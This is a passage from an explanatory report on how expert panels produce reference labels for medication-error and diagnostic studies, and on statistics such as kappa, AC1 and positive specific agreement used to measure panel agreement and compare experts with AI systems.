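The two results are identical because a third vote can change a yes-or-no majority only when the first two differ. But the tie-breaker panel needs an average of 2 + 0.32 = 2.32 judgements per case instead of three, or about 211 instead of 273 for a list of 91 errors. The results match only if the third expert judges as independently as the others, which a junior pharmacist who can see that a professor voted yes may not do.

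### When experts share their mistakes

Experts on the same panel often trained in similar places and follow the same guidelines, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. As a simple model, suppose that in half of the cases all three rely on the same source and give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time, and that in the other half they err independently as before. The majority is then right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.896 = 84.8% of the time, so its gain over a single expert is half what it would be if all errors were independent.

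| Cases in which members think alike | Majority is right | First two experts agree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 89.6% | 68% | 6% |
| **Half** | 84.8% | 84% | 14% |
| **All** | 80% | 100% | 20% |

As panel members become more alike, they agree more often but their labels become less accurate. This is a particular problem for tie-breaker and staged panels, because they re-examine only the cases on which members disagree. If two pharmacists learned the same outdated dosing rule, they will mislabel a case in the same way and it will not be reviewed again.

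A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single expert on hard cases. Suppose each expert is right 95% of the time on three-quarters of the cases but only 35% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those involve an interaction that few people learn about. Each expert's overall accuracy is still 80%. A majority vote of three experts raises that only to 81.5%, because it lowers accuracy on the hard cases from 35% to 28%. With five experts, accuracy on those cases falls to 24%.

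Adding members also doesn't make up for missing information. *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) reports a simulation of 1,944 scenarios in which every expert judged from the results of the same four imperfect tests. The average error in the estimated accuracy of a new test was the same with two, three or ten experts. Better information helped more. When the new test's true sensitivity was 80%, panels whose four tests were each 70% accurate estimated it at between 48.5% and 73.4%. With four tests that were each 80% accurate, the estimates ranged from 60.1% to 77.4%. Real panels are less uniform than simulated ones, but the same limit applies to a vignette. If the note doesn't say why the woman takes omeprazole, ten pharmacists can't work it out, and adding one line about an old bleeding ulcer would improve the label more than adding seven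 pharmacists would.

### When there are more than two answers

A tie-breaker panel is no longer equivalent to a majority vote when members choose among more than two categories. If three experts choose three different codes for the metformin, a majority vote produces no label, but a tie-breaker panel uses the third expert's code.

If there are eight error types, as in the Singapore study, and each expert chooses the right one 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the other seven, three experts would all choose differently in about 9% of cases. The tie-breaker panel would still label every one of these cases, but would be right less than a third of the time. Across all cases, it would be right 92% of the time and wrong 8%, while a majority vote would be right 90% of the time, wrong 2% and undecided for the rest. If a study reports only the final labels, readers can't tell a three-way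 split from a case on which everyone agreed.

In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, a Polish study of diabetic eye disease, three specialists gave three different grades to 28 of 670 eyes. A panel that splits this way can leave the case undecided, as in *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children*, where a child's infection was labelled "indeterminate" when no majority emerged. If the grades have an order, the panel can instead take the middle one, as in *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*. If three members grade the metformin's potential harm 0, 2 and 4, the median is 2, whereas a panel that uses its last member as a tie-breaker could end up with any of the three, depending on who went last. Three members may also be too few to grade severity, since one older harm scale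 that Gates and colleagues reviewed needs at least four.

### Does discussion improve the labels?

Panel members who discuss a case nearly always end up closer to agreement. Handels, Wolfs and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, gave three experts 11 written cases of patients with possible dementia. Working alone, the experts answered three questions about each case, and then they met to discuss their differences. Average agreement rose from 52% to 94%, while the experts' confidence in their diagnoses stayed at 85%. The panel reached some of this agreement by simplifying the answers. When a patient seemed to have both Alzheimer's disease and vascular disease, the panel recorded whichever diagnosis made consensus easier.

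When panel members agree more after discussion, they may have corrected one another's mistakes or only settled on a shared view. An experiment published in 2000 tested these two explanations. Thirteen physicians reviewed the hospital records of 95 patients with dangerous laboratory abnormalities, such as a very low potassium level or digoxin poisoning. They rated each record alone, discussed it in pairs and rated it again. On whether medical care had caused the abnormality, reliability within pairs (a measure of consistency that is 1 when ratings match perfectly) rose from 0.46 to 0.71. If discussion had brought the physicians closer to the truth, reviewers from different pairs should also have agreed more, but reliability between pairs rose only from 0.36 to 0.40. For the overall quality of care, reliability rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs but only from 0.14 to 0.17 between them.

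Partners in that experiment were also more consistent with each other than with outsiders before they had discussed a record, probably because they had learned each other's standards on earlier ones. Bertens and colleagues sensibly recommend that the same members judge every case. This will make the panel more consistent, but part of that consistency may come from shared standards that another panel would not apply.

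Research on AI for eye screening is more favorable to settling disagreement through discussion. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, asked three retina specialists to grade 1,958 photographs for damage from diabetes. The specialists graded alone and then discussed every disputed image until they agreed. Working alone, they each identified between 74% and 82% of the images that they eventually graded as moderate or worse. Their majority vote identified 88.1%, and they identified the other 11.9% only through discussion.

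The 88.1% was measured against the outcome of the discussion, so it doesn't prove that discussion is better than voting. The specialists' changes are more informative. Some had mistaken dust on the camera lens for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and others had missed real ones. Anyone can check such mistakes by looking at the image again. But the specialists also found that the official definitions left some cases between grades unclear, and they agreed on sharper boundaries, which another group might have drawn differently.

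Krause and colleagues also compared two versions of their AI model. The newer version's advantage was larger when they scored both against labels the specialists had discussed. On those labels, a summary score where 1 is perfect rose from 0.942 for the older version to 0.986 for the newer one. Cleaner labels should produce a larger difference, but the team had also used discussed labels to choose the newer version's settings, so it may have partly picked up the specialists' conventions.

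Four years later, a Google team made the missing comparison on chest X-rays. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), two separate groups of radiologists read the same 1,100 images. Three members of each group read each image alone, then discussed disagreements anonymously through a website. The two groups had no contact with each other. The table shows agreement between them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no reliability.

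| Finding | One radiologist from each group | Majority votes | After discussion | Any one "yes" counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fracture** | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| **Enlarged heart** | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| **Airspace opacity** (cloudy lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| **Pneumothorax** (air around the lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| **Pulmonary oedema** (fluid in the lung) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
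| **Nodule** | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Voting improved agreement for every finding. Discussion then resolved 88% of the disagreements inside the groups within two rounds, but it clearly improved agreement between the groups only on fractures and oedema. Agreement between them fell slightly on nodules. After discussing one image with a possible pneumothorax, the two groups reached opposite answers, so at least one group had agreed on a wrong answer.

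Discussion improved agreement on fractures because one radiologist would spot a faint break and the others would accept it once they knew where to look. Counting a fracture whenever any one member saw it worked just as well and needed no discussion. An interaction hidden among 13 medication orders is similar. If one pharmacist notices it, the others can look it up, and outvoting that pharmacist would discard a correct answer. The metformin case is more like oedema, where everyone sees the same thing but disagrees about where to set the threshold. Discussion helped with oedema too, but agreement remained low.

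Discussion also tends to add findings. The retina specialists mostly moved towards more severe grades, and the number of positive X-rays rose for every finding except oedema. The largest effect is in *Staged decision making was an attractive alternative to a plenary approach* (2015), which compared three procedures in patients who might have heart failure. Combining the members' private diagnoses gave a prevalence of 28%, compared with 46% for full discussion of every case and 43% for a staged procedure. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, the figures were 31%, 28% and 28%, so the effect depends on the question. If discussion lengthened a medication panel's reference list in this way, an AI system could lose recall, and probably gain precision, even if its answers stayed the same.

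Discussion is well justified when a member has overlooked a fact, but much less so when members hold different standards. The staged procedure fits this evidence best because it preserves the private answers, comes close to the results of full discussion and saves time. In the dementia study, each expert took about six minutes to judge a case alone, and discussing a disputed case took all three almost nine more minutes. Researchers can also check how well one panel's labels match another's. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, split six experts into two panels and gave both the same 20 patients, along with other patients that each panel judged separately. A medication study could do the same by giving two panels a few of the same vignettes.

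### Structured alternatives to a meeting

The Delphi method is meant to let panel members exchange reasons without the pressure of a meeting. RAND, an American research institute, developed it in the late 1940s and early 1950s to explore whether experts agree. Usually, members answer a questionnaire alone, and a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. Members can then revise their answers, and the cycle repeats until the answers stop changing or the panel reaches a limit set in advance.

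In the metformin case, the family doctor would learn that two unnamed colleagues object to the dose and why. She could change her answer without embarrassment, or keep it without having to argue with a kidney specialist. Anonymity doesn't remove all pressure, though, because a member may give in just because she learns she is outnumbered. The term "Delphi" also covers a range of practices. Handels and colleagues call their procedure an adjusted Delphi method, although it ended in a face-to-face meeting.

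RAND later worked with clinicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, on the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method for deciding when a treatment is appropriate. Panel members receive a summary of the research and rate each treatment from 1 (clearly inappropriate) to 9 (clearly appropriate). They rate alone, meet with a moderator to discuss the results, and then rate again, without having to agree. A treatment is judged "appropriate" if the median rating is 7 to 9 and "inappropriate" if it is 1 to 3. It is "uncertain" if the median falls in between or the members disagree too much. For a panel of eight to ten, that means at least three members rate the treatment 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9.

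Suppose nine experts rate the woman's metformin dose 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7 and 8. The verdict is "uncertain", because five members rated the dose 3 or lower and three rated it 7 or higher. Without that split, the median of 3 would make the dose inappropriate. A simple vote would probably put it on the reference list, giving it a firm label despite the panel's disagreement.

The rating form in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, by Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, covers types of patient rather than individual cases. One example is people with severe angina and disease in two coronary arteries, subdivided by how well the heart pumps. A medication panel could rate "more than 1 g of metformin a day at an eGFR of 30 to 44" in the same way, before anyone labels a vignette. The rating would then apply to every patient in the set who fits the description, so two similar patients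 could not receive different labels because the panel met on different days. Having nine experts rate everything twice would be a lot of work for 91 errors, but much less for the few rules on which guidelines conflict.

### Mixed professions or specialists alone

Gates and colleagues recommend that a panel using their harm scale, HAMEC, have at least three members from several professions, usually pharmacists, nurses and physicians. A chair leads the discussion, and the panel adopts the majority view. Each profession knows different things about drug treatment. A pharmacist is likely to know the dose limits, a physician is likely to know why a colleague might have exceeded them, and a nurse is likely to know whether a ward could carry out any extra monitoring.

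There is evidence that the professions judge care differently. *Peer review of the quality of care* identifies the reviewer's training, as a physician or a nurse practitioner, as a source of systematic bias in judgements of how clinicians managed their patients. *Health Care Quality*, an American research summary, describes a study in which nurses and physicians reviewed the same medical records and agreed on the quality of care only a little more than expected by chance. A panel drawn from one profession would agree more, but its labels would include that profession's bias, which would not be visible in the voting record.

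Specialists know more about their field than generalists do. In the eye study, three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs, and their majority vote differed from the retina specialists' final grade on 193 images. The most common reason, in 36% of these, was that the ophthalmologists had missed the tiny bulges. The comparison favours the specialists because they set the final grades, but missing the bulges is still a real shortcoming. Specialists are also more likely to use terms consistently. *Test evaluation trials present different challenges for trial managers* suggests that differences in specialist training may have led members of one trial's panel to different decisions, despite having decision rules to follow.

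The earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of the trade-off between diversity and expertise. If three similar specialists are each right 80% of the time but think alike in half of the cases, their majority vote is right 84.8% of the time. For three people from different professions who err independently, the figure is 85.5% if each is right 76% of the time, but only 78.4% if each is right 70% of the time. Diversity helps only if every member knows the subject reasonably well. A nurse with long experience of diabetes care may add more to the metformin decision than a third pharmacist, but a surgeon probably would not.

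Three panelists can't cover every specialty in a broad set of vignettes; the Singapore cases covered 16. One solution is to have a pharmacist and a general physician judge every case, joined by a specialist who changes with the subject. The two permanent members keep the standards consistent, and a kidney specialist, for example, has to read only the kidney cases. Bertens and colleagues similarly suggest having a particular member or field of expertise on every panel.

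The tie-breaker on a mixed panel also needs to be chosen with care. Suppose the first two members are a pharmacist and a physician, as in Singapore. If pharmacists tend to list omeprazole without an indication as an error and physicians tend to accept it, they will often split on such cases. The label will then depend on whether the third member is a pharmacist or a physician.

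## How is agreement between panel members measured?

When a pharmacist and a physician split over a case, researchers learn that competent people can disagree about it. To measure how often this happens, they compare the answers that panel members gave on their own. Suppose two pharmacists separately check the same 100 medication orders, and each either flags an order as an error or passes it. The simplest measure is percent agreement:

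Percent agreement = (orders both flagged + orders both passed) / all orders

Some of this agreement could be luck. If each pharmacist flagged ten orders at random without reading any of them, they would still agree on about 82 of the 100, mostly because they would pass the same ones. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, which corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

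The expected agreement is the product of the two pharmacists' flagging rates plus the product of their passing rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

### Two sets of orders with 90% agreement

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| **Both flag** | 45 | 5 |
| **Only the first flags** | 5 | 5 |
| **Only the second flags** | 5 | 5 |
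| **Both pass** | 45 | 85 |

Observed agreement is 0.90 in both sets. In set A each pharmacist flags half of the orders, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In set B each flags a tenth, so expected agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

The pharmacists disagreed on ten orders in each set. Kappa is lower in set B because flags are rarer there, which makes chance agreement more likely. Set B is more like an ordinary ward, where most orders are sound, while set A is more like a test deliberately filled with errors. The same two pharmacists could therefore get very different kappas on the two sets.

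If both pharmacists pass every order, observed and expected agreement are both 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) stresses that kappa is then undefined, not perfect. If one pharmacist passes every order and the other flags five of 100, they agree on 95% of orders, but kappa is 0.

Feinstein and Cicchetti called this dependence on prevalence a paradox in 1990, because agreement can be high while kappa is low. They also found a second paradox, that kappa can rise when raters differ more in how often they flag. If one pharmacist makes all ten of the unshared flags in set B, that pharmacist flags 15 orders and the other flags five, yet kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.46. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) examines both paradoxes.

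The first paradox occurs in real data. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* describes a program that comments on whether clinicians have followed diabetes guidelines. Two experts judged whether each of 172 comments concerned an important issue. They agreed on 158 (92%), but kappa was 0.37, which the paper calls "probably an artifact" of the skew, since both experts rated 153 comments important. The skew does explain the low kappa, but the experts also disagreed on most of the comments that either of them rated unimportant. They both rated five unimportant and split on 14.

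### The dispute over AC1

One popular remedy is AC1, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but replaces expected agreement with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of orders that the two raters flag. Gwet reasoned that raters guess only on the items they are unsure of, so kappa overestimates chance agreement when it treats every order that both raters pass as a possible coincidence. In set B the new term is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

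*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, argues for AC1 on practical grounds. Pairs of raters who diagnosed schizoid personality disorder agreed on 88% to 100% of patients, but one pair had a kappa of 0.565, compared with an AC1 of 0.757. The paper warns that such low kappas undermine clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a measure such as AC1 whenever one answer accounts for more than 60% of cases, which would include nearly every ordinary set of prescriptions.

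Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is the disagreement expected from two raters who flag independently at the same rate. As flags become rarer, two such raters agree more often by chance, yet their AC1 rises. Two pharmacists who each flagged ten of 100 orders at random would have an expected AC1 of about 0.78. Vach and Gerke also show that AC1 can be 0.76 when two raters disagree as much as their flagging rates allow, as would happen if the pharmacists each flagged ten orders but never the same one.

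The table adds this case as set C. PABAK, another adjusted kappa, is twice the percent agreement, minus 1. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which is a ratio. Its numerator is the square of the number of joint flags plus the square of the number of joint passes. Its denominator is the product of the pharmacists' flag totals plus the product of their pass totals.

| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
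|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint flags / joint passes / splits** | 45 / 45 / 10 | 5 / 85 / 10 | 0 / 80 / 20 |
| **Percent agreement** | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.11 |
| **PABAK** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **AC1** | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| **B-statistic** | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| **Positive specific agreement** | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Negative specific agreement** | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

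In set C the pharmacists haven't agreed on a single error, but AC1 and the B-statistic are both above 0.75. A panel that has to write a list of errors can't rely on a measure that behaves like this. The last two rows avoid the problem, and they are also what Cicchetti and Feinstein themselves proposed. Positive specific agreement leaves out the orders that both pharmacists passed:

Positive specific agreement = 2 × joint flags / (2 × joint flags + splits)

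In set B the two pharmacists raised 20 flags in total, and ten of these matched a flag from the other pharmacist, so positive agreement is 0.50. Negative agreement is the same calculation for passes. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) recommends reporting both, because together they tell a clinician who flags or passes an order how likely a colleague is to do the same.

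Kappa instead measures how well raters can tell cases apart in a particular group. De Vet and colleagues compare it to judging a weighing scale. An error of half a kilogram hardly matters for adults whose weights range from 50 to 100 kg, but the same error makes the scale useless for newborn babies. Kappa is useful for deciding whether a classification suits a given population, as long as the study also reports how often each rater flagged cases.

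### Harm levels

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. On a harm scale this is unreasonable, because calling an error "moderate" when a colleague calls it "serious" is a smaller disagreement than calling it "minor". Weighted kappa counts disagreements by their size:

Weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement / weighted expected disagreement)

Linear weights count a difference of two levels twice as heavily as a difference of one, and quadratic weights count it four times as heavily.

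Suppose two panel members grade 100 errors, and each uses "minor" 25 times, "moderate" 50 times and "serious" 25 times. They agree on 80 errors, so ordinary kappa is 0.68. If their grades are one level apart on each of the other 20, kappa with quadratic weights is 0.80. If one grade is minor and the other serious on all 20, it is 0.20. Linear weights give 0.73 and 0.47 for the same two cases, so a study has to say which weights it used. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found by simulation that weighted kappa needs between 20 and 100 cases, depending on the number of levels.

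### Three or more experts

Agreement among three experts can mean that all three agree or that a majority does, but researchers usually average agreement over every pair. If two members flag the woman's omeprazole and the third doesn't, only one of the three pairs agrees, so that item scores 1/3. Fleiss' kappa averages these scores over all items and corrects for the agreement expected by chance, based on how often the members flag items overall.

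The pooled rate assumes that the members are interchangeable. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, advise using each member's own rate when the same people judge every case. In their hypothetical example, five obstetricians read 20 heart-rate traces from unborn babies. Pairs agree on 73% of traces on average, and kappa is 0.45. One obstetrician calls 60% of the traces abnormal, while the others call 30% to 45% abnormal. Without that obstetrician, agreement rises to 88% and kappa to 0.75. The overall kappa alone would not show that one obstetrician caused most of the disagreement.

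Krippendorff's alpha is designed for panels with missing ratings, such as one where a kidney specialist reads only the kidney cases. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it works for categories, ordered levels and numbers. When no ratings are missing, it is usually close to Fleiss' kappa. In set B, alpha is 0.447 and kappa is 0.444.

### Counts and scores

The usual measure of agreement on numbers, such as how many problems each pharmacist lists per vignette, is the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the total variation that comes from real differences between vignettes. Suppose one pharmacist lists 2, 4 and 6 problems in three vignettes and another lists 4, 6 and 8, always two more. The version of the intraclass correlation that ignores this constant difference is 1, and the version that counts it is 0.67, so a study has to report which version it used.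 Neither version shows whether the pharmacists found the same problems, because two lists of four problems could have none in common.

Generalizability theory divides the remaining variation among its sources. For example, a panel might score the severity of errors from 0 to 10, and an analysis might find a variance of 4 between cases, 1 between judges (some are stricter than others), 0.5 between occasions (everyone is stricter on some days) and 2.5 of leftover noise. One judge's score on one occasion then has a reliability of 4 / (4 + 1 + 0.5 + 2.5) = 0.50. Averaging five judges on one occasion divides the judge variance and the noise by five, which raises the reliability to 4 / (4 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.77. Having one judge score everything on two occasions raises it only to 0.62. In this example, a study's budget is better spent on more judges, but it might be better spent on repeat readings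 if scores had varied more between occasions than between judges.

Estimating how much judges' grades vary between occasions requires them to grade the same cases twice, far enough apart to forget their first answers. The gap can be months with vignettes because the cases stay the same, whereas real patients have to be reassessed sooner because their condition may change.

The Spearman-Brown formula, a simpler calculation, predicts how reliability grows as a panel adds similar judges. In the diabetes study, it indicated that raising reliability from 0.37 to 0.70 would take 3.97 times as many experts. The paper multiplied this by the two experts it had and concluded that the panel needed eight. But kappa between two raters normally represents the reliability of one rater, in which case four experts would be enough. Both answers assume that the experts' mistakes are independent.

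### Problems that experts list freely

All of these kappas require a count of the items that both raters judged to have no problem. That count doesn't exist when two pharmacists each write their own list of problems for a vignette, for the same reason that a system's free-text answers have no natural number of true negatives. Positive specific agreement can be calculated without this count.

Suppose the five joint flags and ten splits in set B came from two freely written lists, and a researcher guesses that the pharmacists silently passed 985 other possible problems instead of 85. Percent agreement rises from 90% to 99%. Expected agreement rises to 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802, and kappa becomes (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.495. Adding more joint passes never raises kappa above 0.50, the positive specific agreement. When nearly everything is a pass, two people who flag at random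 rarely flag the same thing, so there is almost no chance agreement on flags to remove.

*Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* (Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues, 2017) gives an example using full-body scans of 84 children. Two radiologists independently listed every abnormality they saw, and a third matched the two lists. Both radiologists reported 173 of the findings, and only one reported the other 76. Positive specific agreement was 2 × 173 / (2 × 173 + 76) = 0.82. Kappa was −0.13, which would mean less agreement than expected by chance, when the number of sites where neither radiologist reported an abnormality was set to zero. It was 0.79 assuming 17 possible sites per child and 0.815 assuming 95.

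Grouping the findings, by contrast, raised kappa to 0.92. The team asked only whether each radiologist had found anything in a child, so two radiologists who reported different abnormalities counted as agreeing. A medication study would make the same mistake if it counted two pharmacists as agreeing whenever both found something wrong with a vignette.

Someone still has to decide which entries on the two lists match. "Clarithromycin raises simvastatin levels" and "risk of rhabdomyolysis from the antibiotic" describe the same problem in different words, while "metformin dose too high" and "metformin contraindicated" look alike but may deserve separate entries. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues, 2026) tested software for matching entries. The software scores each pair of entries between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to mean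 the same thing, and an algorithm finds the pairing of the two lists with the highest total score. Agreement is twice that total divided by the combined number of entries on the two lists. If every score is 0 or 1, this equals positive specific agreement.

To test the scoring methods, Wullschleger and colleagues replaced pairs of terms from medical vocabularies with synonyms and checked whether each method recovered the known level of agreement. Methods that compare the general meaning of two phrases were fast but had trouble distinguishing similar concepts, like the two metformin entries. Language models were promising but slow, because estimating chance agreement requires scoring many random pairs. The team thought a sensible compromise was to use models that check whether each phrase implies the other. Nearly all the methods were less accurate when true agreement was high, so a panel that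 relies on this software should check a sample of its matches by hand.

### Comparing experts with an AI system

Positive specific agreement between two lists also equals the F1 score from treating one list as the reference and scoring the other against it, because the two formulas are the same when written in counts. For example, the first pharmacist's list in set B can serve as the reference. The second pharmacist reported ten problems, of which five are on that list, so precision is 0.50. The reference list has ten problems, of which the second pharmacist found five, so recall is also 0.50. F1 is therefore 0.50, the same as positive specific agreement.

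F1 is also the same whichever panel member's list is the reference. If one pharmacist flags 15 orders and another flags only five of those, the second has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.33 when marked against the first. Swapping their roles swaps precision and recall, but F1 is still 0.50. The evaluation of *RLIMS-P*, a program that extracts facts about proteins from research papers, used F1 to measure agreement between two human curators for this reason.

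Hripcsak and Rothschild showed in 2005 that the average F1 among pairs of experts equals their average positive specific agreement, and that kappa approaches this value as the number of cases that neither expert flags grows. A study can therefore report agreement between its experts on the same scale as its AI system's score. An AI system's F1 of 0.42 looks poor if two experts working independently reach an F1 of 0.90 with each other on the same vignettes, but much less so if they reach only 0.50.

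To compare an AI system's F1 fairly with expert-to-expert F1, the experts and the system must work on the same vignettes under the same matching rule. The reference should also be the same kind of list. Studies usually score the AI system against the panel's final list, whereas expert-to-expert F1 compares two unadjudicated lists, each with its own mistakes. It is fairer to also score the system against each expert's unadjudicated list and average the results.

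Comparing a system's F1 with the experts' kappa is riskier. *Automated ancillary cancer history classification for mesothelioma patients from free-text clinical reports* used that comparison to judge whether a program did as well as a human. The two measures are close when joint passes vastly outnumber flags. In set A, though, the same two pharmacists have a kappa of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.90, so a program that agreed with either of them as well as they agree with each other would appear to outperform them.

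### Why "substantial" agreement has no fixed meaning

Many studies describe kappa values in words, usually with the scale from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. The scale calls values of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical AI data, still refers its users to the scale. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prefers a version in which "substantial" becomes "good", partly because "almost perfect" seems too good to be true.

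On this scale, the pharmacists' agreement is "substantial" in set A and "moderate" in set B, although they disagreed on ten orders in each. Switching from kappa to AC1 would raise set B to "almost perfect" without changing anyone's answers. The labels also don't account for the stakes. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that a level of agreement acceptable for recreational runners' heart rates may be too low for medical care.

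The labels also omit uncertainty. The five obstetricians' kappa of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.67, which runs from "fair" to "substantial". For set B, Carpentier and colleagues' formula gives an interval of about 0.25 to 0.75 around the positive specific agreement of 0.50. Even this interval is too narrow if several of the orders belong to the same patient, because judgements about one patient tend to be correlated. Stating that each pharmacist confirmed about half of the other's flags, with the interval, is more informative than any label.

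### Before adjudication

Researchers need to calculate agreement from the answers members gave before any discussion. If the two pharmacists in set B met and resolved their ten disagreements, their agreement would rise to 100% and their kappa to 1, however hard the original task was. *NepEMO* (2025), a collection of Nepali social media posts labelled for emotion, reports kappas of 0.87 to 0.94 and attributes them to several phases of annotation that helped resolve conflicts. Those figures seem to describe the labels after the annotators had resolved their disagreements, so they can't show how well people would agree on a new post.

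Two measures of agreement are worth keeping when a panel pools its members' lists and then votes on every entry. Agreement between the private lists shows whether members find the same problems unaided. Agreement in the first round of votes shows whether they accept a problem once someone has pointed it out. If agreement is low between the lists but high in the votes, members are overlooking problems, and more readers would help. If it is low in both, members probably hold different standards, and the panel needs clearer rules.

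### Agreement and correctness

None of these measures shows that the labels are right, because experts can agree on a mistake. If neither pharmacist notices that a patient with failing kidneys is taking metformin, both will mark the order as error-free. This raises their percent agreement but does not change their positive specific agreement.

Disagreement between panel members is more conclusive than agreement. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question with one right answer, one of them must be wrong. If two pharmacists disagree on 10 of 100 orders, they have made at least ten mistakes between them, an average error rate of at least 5%. The true rate could be much higher, because both could also be wrong about any of the 90 orders they agreed on.

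## How far do clinicians agree about medication problems?

### Finding problems

When pharmacists review the same patient separately, they tend to agree more on how many medication problems there are than on which ones. Cox, Ashby and colleagues (2021), in *Precision of Medication Therapy Problem Identification and Classification*, gave 20 vignettes to 19 pharmacists in the University of Utah's primary care clinics. All had learned the same medication review method, and each worked alone for up to two and a half hours with the usual online references. The intraclass correlation was 0.45 for the number of problems found in each vignette and 0.30 for which problems were found.

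The paper also reports 78% agreement on specific problems, which is weaker than it sounds because the lowest possible score is about 50%. The score compares each pharmacist's answer with the most common answer, and on a yes-or-no question at least half of the answers always match the most common one.

Cox and colleagues had planned about 35 problems, but the pharmacists listed 140 different ones, in 939 entries. On average, a problem appeared on about seven of the 19 lists, or 35%. If the intraclass correlation (0.30) behaves like a kappa here, the chance that a second pharmacist listed a problem the first had listed was roughly 0.35 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.55.

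Reviewers of hospital records also agree more on how many findings there are than on what they are. In *Development and evaluation of a German Paediatric Trigger Tool (PAED-TT-GER)*, two trained reviewers searched 27 children's records for triggers, which are signs that a patient may have come to harm. The intraclass correlation for the number of triggers was 0.79, but only 60% of the triggers were the same.

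Lists can also differ because people disagree about what is worth listing. *Pharmacist-led medication reviews for geriatric residents in German long-term care facilities* (Bitter, Pehe and colleagues, 2019) covered 94 care-home residents who took an average of 13 drugs a day. Pharmacists from 12 community pharmacies documented 154 problems. Two experienced clinical pharmacists reviewed the same medication without seeing those results, resolved their disagreements and produced a reference list of 235 problems. The two lists had 84 problems in common. Measured against the reference list, the community pharmacists' recall was 36% and their precision 55%, compared with 46% and 52% for the Singapore hospital pharmacists who worked without AI.

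The two experts then judged the 70 problems that only the community pharmacists had documented. They considered four incorrect (3% of everything documented) and the other 66 of minor clinical relevance. So nearly all of the apparent false positives came from disagreement about importance. However, the experts had left these problems off their own list, and they may have called some of them minor rather than admit to overlooking them.

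The community pharmacists probably overlooked some of the 151 reference problems they did not document. Bitter and colleagues suggest that the pharmacists, who knew the residents' doctors, may also have left out advice they expected those doctors to ignore. The pharmacists found 88% of the potentially serious drug interactions, which their software looked for, and 73% of the drugs on a German list of medicines unsuitable for older people, which their training had covered. They found only about a third of the dosage problems. They did not know what each drug was for, and a dose that is too high for one disease may be right for another.

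Whole panels can agree on most harmful events even when kappa is low. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* (Klopotowska, Wierenga and colleagues, 2013), two Dutch teams, each with a senior physician and a senior pharmacist, searched the records of 25 patients for harm from medication. One team found 37 harmful events and the other found 36, with 29 in common. Positive specific agreement was 0.79, but kappa was only 0.24.

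Kappa was low because the study counted very few items that neither team flagged. The published figures imply about six, presumably patients in whom neither team found an event. If the study had counted 100 such items, the same two lists would have given a kappa of 0.72.

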